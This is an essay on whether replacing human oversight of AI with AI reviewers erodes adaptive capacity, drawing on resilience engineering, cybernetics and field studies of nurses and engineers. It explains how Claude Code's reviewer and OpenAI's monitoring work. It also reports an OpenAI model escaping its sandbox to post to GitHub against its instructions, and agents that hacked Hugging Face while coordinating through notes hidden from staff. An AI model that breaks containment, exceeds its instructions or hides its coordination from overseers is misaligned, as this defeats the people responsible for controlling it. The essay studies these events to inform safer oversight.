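# Does automating human oversight of AI remove the adaptive capacity that keeps systems safe?

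## What adaptive capacity is, and which parts of AI oversight are being automated

Human oversight of AI means people watching, checking, stopping or correcting an automated system. AI companies now give much of that work to AI reviewers, which are models that read another model's actions or records and flag, block or report whatever looks dangerous. Researchers in resilience engineering, the branch of safety research that studies how systems cope with unplanned events, hold that complex systems stay safe partly because people close to the work notice and handle problems the designers did not foresee. A company that removes those people from routine oversight may therefore lose a protection that its tests never measured.

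Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, shows the change on a small scale. It is a language model that writes software and runs commands on a developer's machine. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command. The developer answered yes or no, sometimes without reading the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from August 14, 2026, an AI reviewer would rule on commands by default for individual and team plans. When the reviewer blocks a command, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the developer. The program goes back to asking about each command only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

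Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked. So do edits inside the project folder, which the developer can look over later. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking, and then reasons at more length about anything it flagged. The reviewer sees the developer's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to allow an action, and withholds the results of earlier commands because an attacker might have planted instructions in them.

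A reviewer without the command results cannot tell whether an agent looked up a job's identifier or made it up, though a developer who was paying attention could scroll up and see. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name.

### Adaptive capacity and its neighbours

The attentive developer brings a small piece of adaptive capacity to that moment. In *Resilience is a Verb* (2018), David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, defines adaptive capacity as the potential to adjust patterns of activity when the kinds of events, opportunities and disruptions change. This potential has to exist before the event that requires it. People with adaptive capacity may follow the plan all day, provided they keep asking whether it still fits. Woods points to space shuttle mission control, whose staff practised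 for anomalies but expected the next one to differ from all those they had practised.

*A resilience glossary shaped by context* (Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues, 2023) found that some authors use "adaptive capacity" to mean skill during a disruption, while others use it to mean learning between disruptions. The glossary itself uses the second meaning. Woods's definition includes both, and oversight needs both because people have to stop the strange command and change the rules afterwards.

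A system can be reliable, robust and redundant without having much adaptive capacity. A reliable system meets its required performance over long periods. Mentges and colleagues extend this to unfavourable conditions, but a reliability record covers only conditions the system has already met, so in practice reliability means few failures in expected circumstances. In his slides, Woods defines robustness as the ability to handle disruptions that designers have modelled well. For example, a levee is robust against floods up to the height its engineers chose. Redundancy means having spare parts, so that if one component fails, another can do its job. But spares of the same make can fail together, and so can two copies of one AI reviewer.

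In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2016) calls a system brittle if its performance collapses suddenly when events push it past its limits. The opposite is graceful extensibility, Woods's term for the ability to stretch at those limits. A reliable system can still be brittle. Suppose an AI reviewer consistently blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous commands in its tests, and every command in the tests is dangerous by itself. If agents then begin to do damage through long series of individually harmless commands, the reviewer may block none of them, and its test score will not change.

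An event like that is a surprise in the technical sense, meaning that it does not fit the model of the world behind the reviewer's rules and training. Whether an event is a surprise in this sense does not depend on how rare it is. A rare fault that the manual covers is a foreseen hazard, while something that happens every week can be a surprise if the system's designers never thought of it.

Woods adds that people usually handle surprises so smoothly that their managers hardly notice the work, and so the managers undercut the resources it depends on. The argument is plausible but also convenient, because it is hard to disprove the existence of a protection that nobody sees. Only studies of actual work can settle how much of this protection there is.

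### Work as imagined and work as done

*Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) distinguishes how people assume a job should go ("work as imagined") from how it actually goes ("work as done"). Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, thinks nobody can prescribe work exactly, even in principle, because every prescription assumes certain working conditions. This problem is worst when people write procedures for others who will work at another time and place, because the writers get little feedback.

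Permission prompts fit this description. In the imagined work, a developer weighs each command. In practice, Anthropic reports, users approved 97% of the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off. This is awkward for resilience engineering because the adaptations Woods describes keep a system going where the plan would have failed, whereas these developers adapted to a nuisance by removing the safeguard.

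A 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they seem to use their judgement more when there is something substantial to evaluate.

Hollnagel and Clay-Williams, in *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, decline to call either version of work the right one. The same caution applies to the AI reviewer, because its block rules are themselves work as imagined. Anthropic's engineers wrote them in advance and at a distance from any particular developer's project. The engineers did give the reviewer some discretion by instructing it to judge a command by its real effect and not its wording. How well it handles situations they did not anticipate is an empirical question.

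### Four abilities

*How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* (Hollnagel, 2010) divides resilience into four abilities and offers questions for rating an organisation on each. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to AI agents.

| Ability | What an organisation must do | Example in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Consider developments beyond the range of current operations | Ask what a more capable model might attempt |
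| Monitor | Watch its own performance and its surroundings for early signs of trouble | Notice that agents have begun to leave each other notes |
| Respond | Know what to do and when, and have the resources to do it in time | Block a command or stop a training run |
| Learn | Draw the right lessons from experience, successes included | Rewrite the rules after an incident or a near miss |

The list is useful for assessing automation because it can strengthen one ability while weakening another. An automated reviewer that blocks more bad commands improves responding, but learning may suffer if nobody reads what it blocked. Hollnagel thinks every organisation needs some of all four abilities, but he sets no correct balance among them. A fire brigade, for example, needs responding more than anticipating. He says all organisations put some effort into responding, but very few put serious effort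 into anticipating. Woods lists synchronising (keeping different roles and levels coordinated) instead of monitoring. Synchronising also matters when several teams share oversight of one model.

A high rating on the four abilities indicates readiness, but safety needs separate evidence. Hollnagel claims that being resilient makes an organisation safe, since nothing can go right and wrong at the same time. But an AI agent can complete a task and break containment in the same act. OpenAI describes a model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service, while the instructions of the coding project it was working on asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub.

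### The tasks that make up AI oversight

"Oversight" covers several jobs. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves the word for governance and review after the fact, and calls real-time intervention "control". Regulators often use the terms interchangeably. This section uses "oversight" for both because companies are automating both.

**Approving single actions.** A person compares a command with what they wanted and what they know about the machine. This task mainly uses the ability to respond. Claude Code's reviewer takes over nearly all of it, although Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR", a proposed change to shared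 code, as consent to forcibly overwrite the code's history, which the user had not mentioned.

**Watching running agents.** Overseeing a whole course of work, which may last hours, requires the ability to monitor. A person reads logs and looks for patterns that no single step reveals. An AI reviewer can read far more logs, including the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that could read this text did better than those that saw only actions. In August 2026, OpenAI said monitoring was mandatory whenever its stronger models use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. It said this takes additional computing equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored agents use.

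**Auditing models before release.** Auditors try to make a system fail before the public can, which exercises anticipation. An AI reviewer can generate many test cases and grade the results. Anthropic has had a model score the harm in real Claude Code sessions from 0 to 10, and the same method would work on test transcripts. Deciding which failures to look for is harder to automate. To find out what its command reviewer missed, Anthropic had an outside company, Apollo Research, attack it, and then had Apollo test the improved version on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

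**Investigating incidents.** Investigators reconstruct what happened so that an organisation can learn from it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had been leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents were involved over one week, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Three people did the work on site, over six days in total (summary reposted by beSpacific, 2026). They could not have read the agents' full records in that time, so searching and sorting are obvious work for an AI. The investigators still have to choose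 what to search for and decide when an explanation is good enough.

**Deciding to halt** is also a form of response, but it takes authority as well as judgement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Software already makes some small decisions to halt. When Claude Code runs with no user present and reaches its limit of blocked commands, the program shuts the process down. OpenAI's rule for monitoring flags is partway between human and automatic decisions. People judge each flag, but if a team cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects the team to pause the activity.

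AI can have one of two roles in any of these tasks. In automated oversight, AI reviewers make the routine decisions and people see only what the reviewers pass on. In AI-assisted oversight, people still decide, and AI helps them find and weigh the evidence. Oversight can include a person and still be automated. For example, Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a human to tick a box, with no provision for that human to disagree.

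### What removing people could cost

The question is whether letting AI reviewers take over the routine decisions in one of these tasks makes the whole arrangement of people, models and procedures less able to handle surprises, even where it handles foreseen hazards better.

Removing a person from oversight could mean losing their ability to notice problems, their judgement, their authority or their spare time, and any one of these can be lost without the others. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, machines do much of the noticing, while the team keeps judgement and authority. A person who only ticks boxes has formal authority but little chance to notice anything.

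Spare time can even grow, since a developer who no longer answers dozens of prompts has more attention for unusual problems. But Woods argues that organisations use improvements to do more, faster, which uses up the slack. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. Among its business customers, users of the automated reviewer complete about 25% more pull requests, though keen users may have been the first to switch.

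Automating oversight could affect adaptive capacity in three ways. The capacity may be lost, so that surprises a person would once have caught go uncaught. Something better may replace it. That depends heavily on what people were catching before, and in Anthropic's own experiment with paid testers, the AI reviewer stopped far more planted dangerous commands than the humans did. Or the capacity may move to other people or to the machines. The engineers who maintain Claude Code's block rules, the administrators who adjust them and the outside testers who attack them do some of the thinking that individual developers were once supposed to do at the permission prompt.

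Automation may also affect each ability differently. A company could get faster and more consistent responses from its AI reviewers, leave anticipating problems to a small team of specialists, and lose what it used to learn from thousands of developers who noticed odd commands and complained.

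## Theoretical reasons to expect a loss, and the case that machines can adapt too

The arguments that automation reduces a system's adaptive capacity are decades older than AI reviewers. They come from cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), research on process plants and cockpits, and resilience engineering. Some are weaker when applied to AI than they first seem, and the oldest applies to both people and machines.

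### The law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby treated control as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance sets the row, and a regulator, which could be a thermostat or a person, responds to that row by selecting a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome, and the goal is to get the same good outcome every time. Ashby first assumes that no outcome occurs twice in a column, so the same response to two different disturbances never gives the same outcome.

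Take nine disturbances and three replies. Each column contains the good outcome once at most, so the regulator can reach it against no more than three disturbances. The same holds for every other outcome. Nine disturbances therefore produce at least 9 ÷ 3 = 3 different outcomes, however cleverly the regulator plays. If V stands for variety on a logarithmic scale, the law is:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(replies)

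Once the outcomes are as uniform as the available responses can make them, only a larger set of responses can make them more uniform. For example, a press photographer with twenty kinds of subject, each needing a different exposure and focus, needs a camera with at least twenty settings.

This seems to favor keeping people in oversight, because a developer at a permission prompt can refuse, ask a colleague or look in another window, while Claude Code's reviewer can only allow or block. But Ashby then relaxes the assumption. If each outcome occurs k times in a column, the minimum falls by log k, because one reply can now deal with k disturbances. Blocking is such a reply, since it gives many different dangerous commands the same outcome, in which nothing happens. Two replies may therefore be enough for safety, though some harmless work will be stopped needlessly.

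The regulator still has to know which row it is in, and Ashby shows that it can regulate no better than it can take in and pass on information. Better reasoning cannot make up for the command results that Claude Code's reviewer never sees. The developers who approved 97% of their prompts were narrow channels too. A yes-or-no answer that comes out "yes" 97% of the time carries at most about 0.2 bits of information, whereas one that splits evenly can carry a full bit. (A rare "no" can still be worth a lot.)

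Ashby applied the law to dictators, who by this measure can regulate no more than any other single person can. The same limit applies to a few engineers who write rules for everybody's projects. They can avoid it only by building a reviewer that takes in the variety of each case itself.

Ashby's law is a theorem about tables, so it "owes nothing to experiment", as he put it, and no invention can break it. It applies to responding and monitoring, two of the four abilities. Under the law, responding depends on the number of useful replies, and monitoring depends on the information that arrives. The mathematics is the same whether a person or a machine supplies the replies and the information.

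### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is about the people left in charge of automated systems, mainly in process plants. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can, leaving operators the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators must also watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge describes three difficulties with this arrangement, each of which needs a different remedy.

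Skill fades without use. When experienced operators change the output of a plant, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level. Inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the output swings back and forth. An expert who has spent months watching a machine may have become an inexperienced operator again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they build a working understanding of a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Yet the operator takes over only when something is wrong, when the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge reports a worry that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators would not have.

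The second difficulty affects even an operator in full practice. To decide quickly, a person needs to know the current state of the process, which takes time to learn. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who receives an alert from the sixth hour of an AI agent's work hasn't followed the first five hours. OpenAI's rule of pausing after 30 minutes unless the team can show a false alarm gives the team about as much time to investigate as those operators took to settle in.

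The third is passive watching. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for only about half an hour. Machines therefore have to watch for rare abnormalities, and Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm itself stops working. Asking operators to write a log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if it decides faster and weighs more factors than they can. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how far that judgement can be trusted.

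The first two difficulties weaken responding and the third weakens monitoring. Practice on a simulator helps operators keep their skills, but it doesn't show them what the plant is doing today. For operators who lack that current knowledge, Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and does little harm. An aircraft can't be shut down in flight, but a coding agent can usually be paused. Pausing it may lose an afternoon's work, so not knowing what it did in the last five hours matters much less than it would in a cockpit. It matters more if the agent is halfway through moving a hospital's live database, because stopping then could do serious harm.

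### Graceful extensibility and saturation

Bainbridge looked at one operator and one plant, while Woods's theory of graceful extensibility (2018) covers whole networks of people and machines. Woods assumes that resources are always finite and that change continues, and derives ten "proto-theorems" from these assumptions. Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues (2021) set out and test the proto-theorems in *Graceful extensibility in asset management*.

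The theory's basic element is the unit of adaptive behaviour, which can be a person, a team, a company or anything else that adjusts what it does as conditions change. Each unit can cope with a limited range of demands, and the unused part of that range is its capacity for manoeuvre. When current demands use up the whole range, the unit is saturated and cannot respond adequately to the next demand, even if it was performing well shortly before.

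In slides on urban firefighting, Woods (2019) notes that a commander who waits until the need is certain to ask for more crews asks too late. Commanders therefore avoid situations in which everyone is busy by holding some crews back, even though those crews look wasteful on a quiet day.

No unit can hold enough reserve for every event, so the remaining proto-theorems concern how units affect their neighbours and the limits on what each unit can see. When one unit nears saturation, others can lend it capacity or make its trouble worse by protecting their own targets. Units also need one kind of capacity for ordinary work and another for work near their limits, and investment in either constrains the other. They also tend to misjudge how much they can handle.

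Woods lists three ways such networks break down and a skill that protects against each. Trouble may grow faster than the responses to it, which anticipation helps prevent. Groups may work at cross-purposes, which calls for coordination. Or an organisation may stay stuck in an approach that used to work, so it needs to learn before an accident happens.

### Where the saved time goes

A company could keep the time that automation saves as a reserve, but the law of stretched systems is a reason to doubt that it will. Hollnagel (2018), who credits the law to Lawrence Hirschhorn, writes that under this law every system runs at full capacity and people use any improvement to reach "a new intensity and tempo of activity", so savings become extra output. Woods adds that the larger and faster system then develops new kinds of trouble, with high-frequency trading as one example.

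Despite its name, this is a tendency, since managers can decide to keep slack, as fire brigades do. But managers may not be able to tell from the usual figures that the slack has gone, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a team that can review 100 cases a day receives 60. The company then installs an AI reviewer, which settles most cases itself, and keeps a smaller team that can review 20 cases a day and receives 12. Both teams run at 60% of capacity, but the original team could take on 40 extra cases a day and the smaller one can take on only 8. If 30 unexpected cases arrive one day on top of the usual load, the original team could have reviewed them all that day. The smaller team would end the day 22 cases behind and need nearly three more days to catch up, provided nothing else went wrong.

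The example assumes that the AI reviewer passes every unexpected case to the people. Other assumptions give very different results:

| What the AI reviewer does with the 30 unexpected cases | Cases reaching the smaller team | Share of its capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on all 30 | 42 | 210% |
| Settles 22 correctly, passes on 8 | 20 | 100% |
| Settles 24 correctly, passes on 6 | 18 | 90% |
| Settles all 30 as routine, wrongly | 12 | 60% |

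The reviewer already settles 80% of ordinary cases. If it does equally well with unexpected ones, the smaller team runs at 90% of capacity, as the larger team would have. The smaller team gets more cases than it can handle only if the reviewer settles fewer than 22 of the 30 unexpected cases. Whether the smaller team is more brittle in this example therefore depends on how well the AI's success with ordinary cases carries over to unexpected ones.

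The company could also have kept the larger team. If all 30 cases had been passed on, that team would have had 42 cases and room for 100, which is more reserve than it had before the automation.

### Literal-minded machines

The bottom row of the table is the worst case, although the team's workload looks normal. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who gave cybernetics its name, warned of this kind of failure in 1950. *Risks Out-of-Control* (Woods, 2025) restates his warning that a literal-minded machine cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the real one. The machine does what would be correct in the modeled world and causes harm because the real world is different. Suppose a reviewer treats all commands to a test server as harmless, and someone has since connected that server to live customer records. The reviewer will keep approving deletions there without passing any on, because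 it detects nothing unusual.

Wiener also harshly criticized the people who buy such machines. Hollnagel quotes him on "gadget worshippers", who are impatient with human "undependability and unpredictability". Some of that unpredictability is error, but some comes from people adapting their response to the case in front of them, and Ashby's law requires that kind of variety.

### The argument in premises

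Together these ideas give an argument for expecting a loss:

1. Surprises never run out.
2. An AI reviewer can handle only some of them.
3. People now absorb the rest.
4. Automation takes away those people's practice, presence or spare time.
5. So the system's capacity to handle surprises falls.

The conclusion does not follow, because an AI reviewer that misses some surprises may also catch many that people used to miss. Adaptive capacity could then rise even if the first four statements are true. The argument also needs the premise that automation adds less capacity than it removes.

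**Surprises will almost certainly keep occurring.** Bainbridge points out that written procedures cannot cover every possibility and that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. AI developers also keep replacing the models they oversee, and each new model may behave in new ways. But the argument for expecting a loss of safety requires surprises that are frequent or serious, and one trivial surprise a year would not be enough. Woods lists "it rarely happens" among the excuses organisations make for not investing in adaptive capacity, and calls these excuses wrong "empirically, technically, and theoretically", but does not give a rate. AI companies could measure the rate by counting incidents that no rule or test had covered, per million agent actions, and could check whether it falls while a model stays in service.

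No finite reviewer, human or machine, can handle everything. The disagreement is about whether machines are especially bad at handling surprises, and resilience engineers are not fully united on this. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods calls catching surprises "a fundamentally human capability". But the units in Woods's theory of graceful extensibility need not be human. An abstract for a plenary lecture from IEEE CSS, a society of control engineers, extends graceful extensibility to all adaptive systems, including biological ones. Woods cites a flight-control algorithm designed to improve graceful extensibility, and the 2025 slides apply capacity for manoeuvre to "all agents at all scales", including software.

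The two positions are compatible if the remark about humans describes the automation of its time, which mostly followed fixed rules. General-purpose language models, by contrast, can work out what a command would do even if no rule mentions it. They can also show initiative, which Woods puts first among the capabilities that continuous adaptation requires. The OpenAI model that spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox showed considerable initiative, but it also illustrates Woods's warning that undirected initiative leads to work at cross-purposes.

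Adaptation involves more than handling one strange case. Surfing Complexity's *Plus c'est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021) recounts that Woods also requires a unit at any scale to be able to adjust how it adapts. An automated reviewer whose training and instructions stay fixed between updates can reason about a surprise, but it won't learn from it. But one update reaches every copy of the reviewer at once, while no company could retrain thousands of developers in an afternoon. How well the reviewer learns therefore depends heavily on whether someone studies its mistakes and changes it.

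Making machines more flexible can also make their failures harder to spot. For this reason, Bainbridge did not want computers to imitate the way human performance declines gradually under strain. Automation can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge wrote, "Automatic systems should fail obviously". An AI reviewer that improvises well at its limits may give the people backing it up little warning that it has reached those limits.

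A fair test would give AI and human reviewers the same information about kinds of hazards that neither the rules nor the training covered. It would record what they missed and what they referred for a second opinion. It would also have to check whether different models miss the same cases, since a second reviewer adds little if it shares the first one's errors.

**Are people absorbing the rest?** This premise is the weakest for some kinds of oversight. If people cannot watch for rare events, as Bainbridge argues, a company loses little by removing people whose only job was to watch for them. Bainbridge also notes that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for their own work, though they may miss it in others. By that reasoning, a developer editing a file is a better safeguard for that file than one who clicks "yes" on a stream of commands.

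According to Woods's law of fluency, skilled work looks easy from outside, but the law is no substitute for evidence. Supporting the premise requires records of cases in which a person stopped something that every automatic check had let through. A company could get better evidence by removing the human check from a random sample of low-stakes tasks and comparing the results.

Even such a trial might undercount what people contribute to safety. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, object to treating people as components of work systems. If they are right, counting what a person catches at a checkpoint misses other ways that person makes the work safer. For example, a developer might reword a task so that a dangerous command never comes up.

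**Automation does not have to take away practice, presence and spare time.** Bainbridge suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If managers find this laughable, Bainbridge writes, they must provide a simulator. Training should cover general strategies, as it did at mission control, because the next fault may be one nobody has seen.

All this costs money, and the cost grows as the automation improves. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Comparing companies' staffing, hours of practice and workload on the worst day, before and after automation, would show whether they make that investment. How much skill people lose when companies don't make it has to be measured.

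Automating oversight clearly could, in some cases, add more adaptive capacity than it removes. Copies of an AI reviewer can be started in minutes, so a high volume of cases is less likely to overwhelm them than a human team. But identical copies don't widen the range of responses, since a thousand copies with the same training and information are likely to respond to any one case in much the same way. Automation may therefore be a net gain for a flood of familiar cases and a net loss for a handful of strange ones, and only results from both kinds of case would settle the question.

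### Could the theory be wrong?

A theory that explained every outcome would not help anyone decide whether to automate. Ashby's law cannot be proved false, but it does not apply where its assumptions do not hold. Bainbridge's claims are easy to test, since researchers can time operators as they take over from a machine after months without practice and count their errors.

Woods's theory is more problematic. Moerman and colleagues made what they describe as a first attempt to test it empirically, using the introduction of the V250, a high-speed train between Amsterdam and Brussels. It entered commercial service in December 2012, years late, and the operators withdrew it less than six weeks later, after ice caused one train to lose a base plate. The researchers broke the theory's ten proto-theorems into 24 patterns and found 21 of them in the records of the case.

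That is less impressive than it sounds. They chose the case because it had failed, and a single researcher did all the coding. Several of the patterns, such as that every unit has limits and that some events fall outside them, would fit almost any large project. The three they did not find are among the most distinctive: capacity for manoeuvre as a measure of remaining reserve, risk as a function of that reserve, and the difference between ordinary capacity and capacity near the limits. They say they did not find the first because capacity for manoeuvre "currently lacks measurability".

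Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, agree with Woods that a highly reliable system can be brittle, but they also describe resilience as poorly defined and difficult to measure. They add that a system's ability to recover becomes visible only after something has failed. Mentges and colleagues cite critics who call resilience a buzzword, and a review that compared 251 definitions of it. With so many definitions, anyone can find one under which a given company was resilient until it failed.

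Still, the theory makes some predictions that could fail. Woods writes that as systems grow in scale and interdependence, average performance improves while the proportion of large collapses rises. If AI companies automated oversight and found over several years that small and large failures became rarer at the same rate, that would count against his claim. Evidence that companies routinely kept the time AI reviewers save as slack, instead of filling it with more work, would count against the law of stretched systems.

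The theory about capacity for manoeuvre can also be tested in a way that could prove it wrong. Researchers could send the same unannounced burst of unusual cases to two review teams with equally good records and the same average workload as a share of capacity, where one team has room for 40 more cases and the other has room for 8. If the theory is right, the amount of spare room should be a better predictor than past records of which team copes. The timing of the test matters because a newly automated team still has the skills it learned by doing the work by hand. A good result in the first year would be weak evidence about the fifth, so the researchers would need to decide in advance how long to wait.

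## Field studies of how frontline workers keep systems running

The case for keeping people in oversight depends on the assumption that they deal with surprises that rules and machines miss. Researchers have looked for this in hospitals, software companies and cockpits, mostly by watching people work or reviewing incidents with those who handled them. They found plenty of adaptation, but it is much harder to establish how much harm it prevents.

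### Nurses, gaps and bar codes

A patient's care has many breaks in it. For example, information goes missing when one shift hands over to the next or when a patient moves to a rehabilitation centre. Cook, Render and Woods (2000), in *Gaps in the continuity of care and progress on patient safety*, call these breaks gaps and argue that they rarely cause harm because doctors, nurses and pharmacists anticipate and bridge them. This work is so much a part of the job that even the people doing it don't see it as separate.

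The paper is a commentary illustrated with two cases from the news, so it doesn't count how many gaps were bridged. If a gap harms nobody, a nurse may have bridged it, or it may never have been dangerous. Cook and colleagues also admit that little is known about how people cope with the new gaps that appear when a system changes.

Two years later, Patterson, Cook and Render described such a change in *Improving Patient Safety by Identifying Side Effects from Introducing Bar Coding* (2002). The US Veterans Health Administration was installing a bar-code system in all its hospitals. A nurse scans the patient's wristband, a laptop on the drug cart lists the drugs due, and the nurse scans each drug before giving it. A warning appears if the drug, dose or time doesn't match the order. Emily Patterson followed seven nurses for 21 hours at one hospital before the change, and 26 nurses for 60 hours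 at three hospitals after it. The researchers picked out 67 episodes from the notes.

One of these shows both the value and the risk of adaptation. A patient with continuing chest pain arrived on a short-staffed ward. The nurse expected a doctor to order heart drugs, but the bar-code screen showed none because it hid orders that a pharmacist had not yet verified. The nurse checked the separate ordering system, found two orders, borrowed one of the drugs from another patient's drawer and gave it. The nurse had anticipated the orders and responded quickly, but had also skipped the pharmacist's check for allergies and interactions. The software would not record the dose at the time and logged it several hours late, which could have misled the next shift about when another dose was due.

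Patterson and colleagues found five side effects of the new system:

- The software dropped some overdue drugs from the list without asking. Nurses were surprised by this but noticed, and gave the drugs anyway.
- Doctors stopped looking. In a focus group, seven out of seven junior doctors said they did not routinely check a patient's drugs in the new system, because it took too long. They estimated that at another hospital, which used paper, they had reviewed each patient's orders about three times a week.
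- Busy nurses took shortcuts. Every nurse typed in at least one patient's number instead of scanning the wristband.
- Nurses worried more about being on time, since the software made them type an explanation for late drugs. One thought that colleagues would now put off other tasks that should not wait.
- Unusual orders became laborious. A pharmacist needed 17 minutes and 14 separate orders to enter a gradually falling dose. Before the change, a pharmacist estimated, approving such an order took less than a minute.

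The doctors' lost habit matters most for the question of automation. Nobody had decided to remove that check on the orders. The doctors had made it because the paper record was quick to read, and they stopped when the paper record was gone.

The shortcuts are harder to judge. Some nurses typed the number because the wristband would not scan, or because they did not want to wake the patient. Others wanted to prepare the drugs away from the bedside so that patients' requests would not distract them from spotting mistakes in the orders. These nurses gave up one safeguard to protect another, and an observer cannot tell which would have caught more errors.

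The researchers had set out to find harmful side effects and did not measure the benefits, which seem substantial. A study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston found that bar-coding with an electronic drug record greatly reduced errors in transcribing orders and giving drugs, according to Today's Geriatric Medicine, a trade magazine. *Implementing a New Electronic Health Record System in a University Hospital* describes how staff at a Finnish hospital reported fewer errors in the steps that used scanning after it was introduced, but more errors in ordering. Nurses there had previously been able to give a drug regardless of what the original order said. Perhaps they had been correcting bad orders at the bedside, and the new system merely revealed those errors.

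Pharmacists at a children's hospital, interviewed for *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, said barcode scanning replaced a colleague's manual double-check and made the work safer. They are probably right about the foreseen hazard of picking up the wrong drug. But *Complexities and capabilities of Scan4Safety in NHS hospitals* points to a case that scanning handles badly, in which the patient's wristband is wrong and staff assume it is right. A colleague who has met the patient might notice the error.

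### Hospitals without spare beds

People can adapt only if they have spare resources. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes a large US hospital where surgeons had almost finished an operation but could not clear the theatre because the recovery room was full. One patient in the recovery room was waiting for an intensive-care bed. The patient in that bed was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was taken by a man who was ready to go home and whose relative was late to collect him.

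"Going solid" is nuclear engineers' slang for a boiler filling completely with water. Without a cushion of steam, the boiler suddenly behaves differently and becomes hard to control. The hospital stayed solid for about five weeks. Its units would normally have absorbed each other's delays, but none could while all of them were full. Nurses and administrators coped by matching each new surgical patient with a patient they expected to discharge, and senior managers began making decisions about individual beds.

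Some of the ways staff coped made things worse. Cook and Rasmussen describe staff who claim that a free bed is still being cleaned, overstate how ill their patients are to get more nurses, or keep a recovered patient in intensive care to hold the bed for a later one. Each tactic helps one unit but prolongs the shortage for the hospital. The paper presents a model illustrated with cases, so it cannot show how common these tactics are. It does show that the ability to respond depends partly on the organisation, and that good staff cannot supply it alone once there is no spare capacity.

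### Engineers handling outages

Software engineers work under conditions closer to those of AI oversight. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* records a March 2017 meeting in New York where about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University compared incidents. Each company presented one incident it had chosen, and the others asked its engineers what they had seen, guessed and tried.

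In one incident, an attempt to set up a single test server went wrong, and an automatic process began installing an incompatible version of a web-server program on several hundred machines, in batches ten minutes apart. The engineers had to work out how many machines they could do without while they looked for the cause. Some of their monitoring tools had also failed because they relied on the same program. Restarting the program worked, though clearing up took several hours. The site stayed up in the meantime partly by luck, because the updating process was broken on a few servers and they went on running the old version.

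Another team found that even simple commands took minutes to run. The underlying cause was a jammed logging program, but the delay was severe because the company also recorded every command its engineers typed, for audits and later reviews. Each command had to wait for the recorder, which was waiting for the log, so a tool for overseeing the engineers was obstructing the repair.

All three teams were surprised by how their own systems worked. When the engineers could no longer make sense of the automated tools, they went back to typing basic commands and reading raw logs. More experts joined quickly, some without being asked, but bringing each one up to date took time away from the repair. The teams also gave up lesser goals to protect more important ones.

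This evidence concerns how people respond to incidents and, less encouragingly, how they learn from them. The companies held reviews after incidents, where people often said they had not known the system worked that way. But few engineers ever consulted the reports of earlier reviews, which one participant called "a write-only memory".

SNAFUcatchers claim that without engineers' constant effort such platforms would stop working, many of them within days and all within a year. Nobody at the workshop measured this. The companies also picked incidents that their engineers managed to contain, so we can learn from them how engineers contain incidents but not how often they fail to. People also make many of the changes that lead to incidents. The web-server failure stemmed from a mistaken belief that installing one server could not affect the rest.

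### Malfunctions managed by pilots

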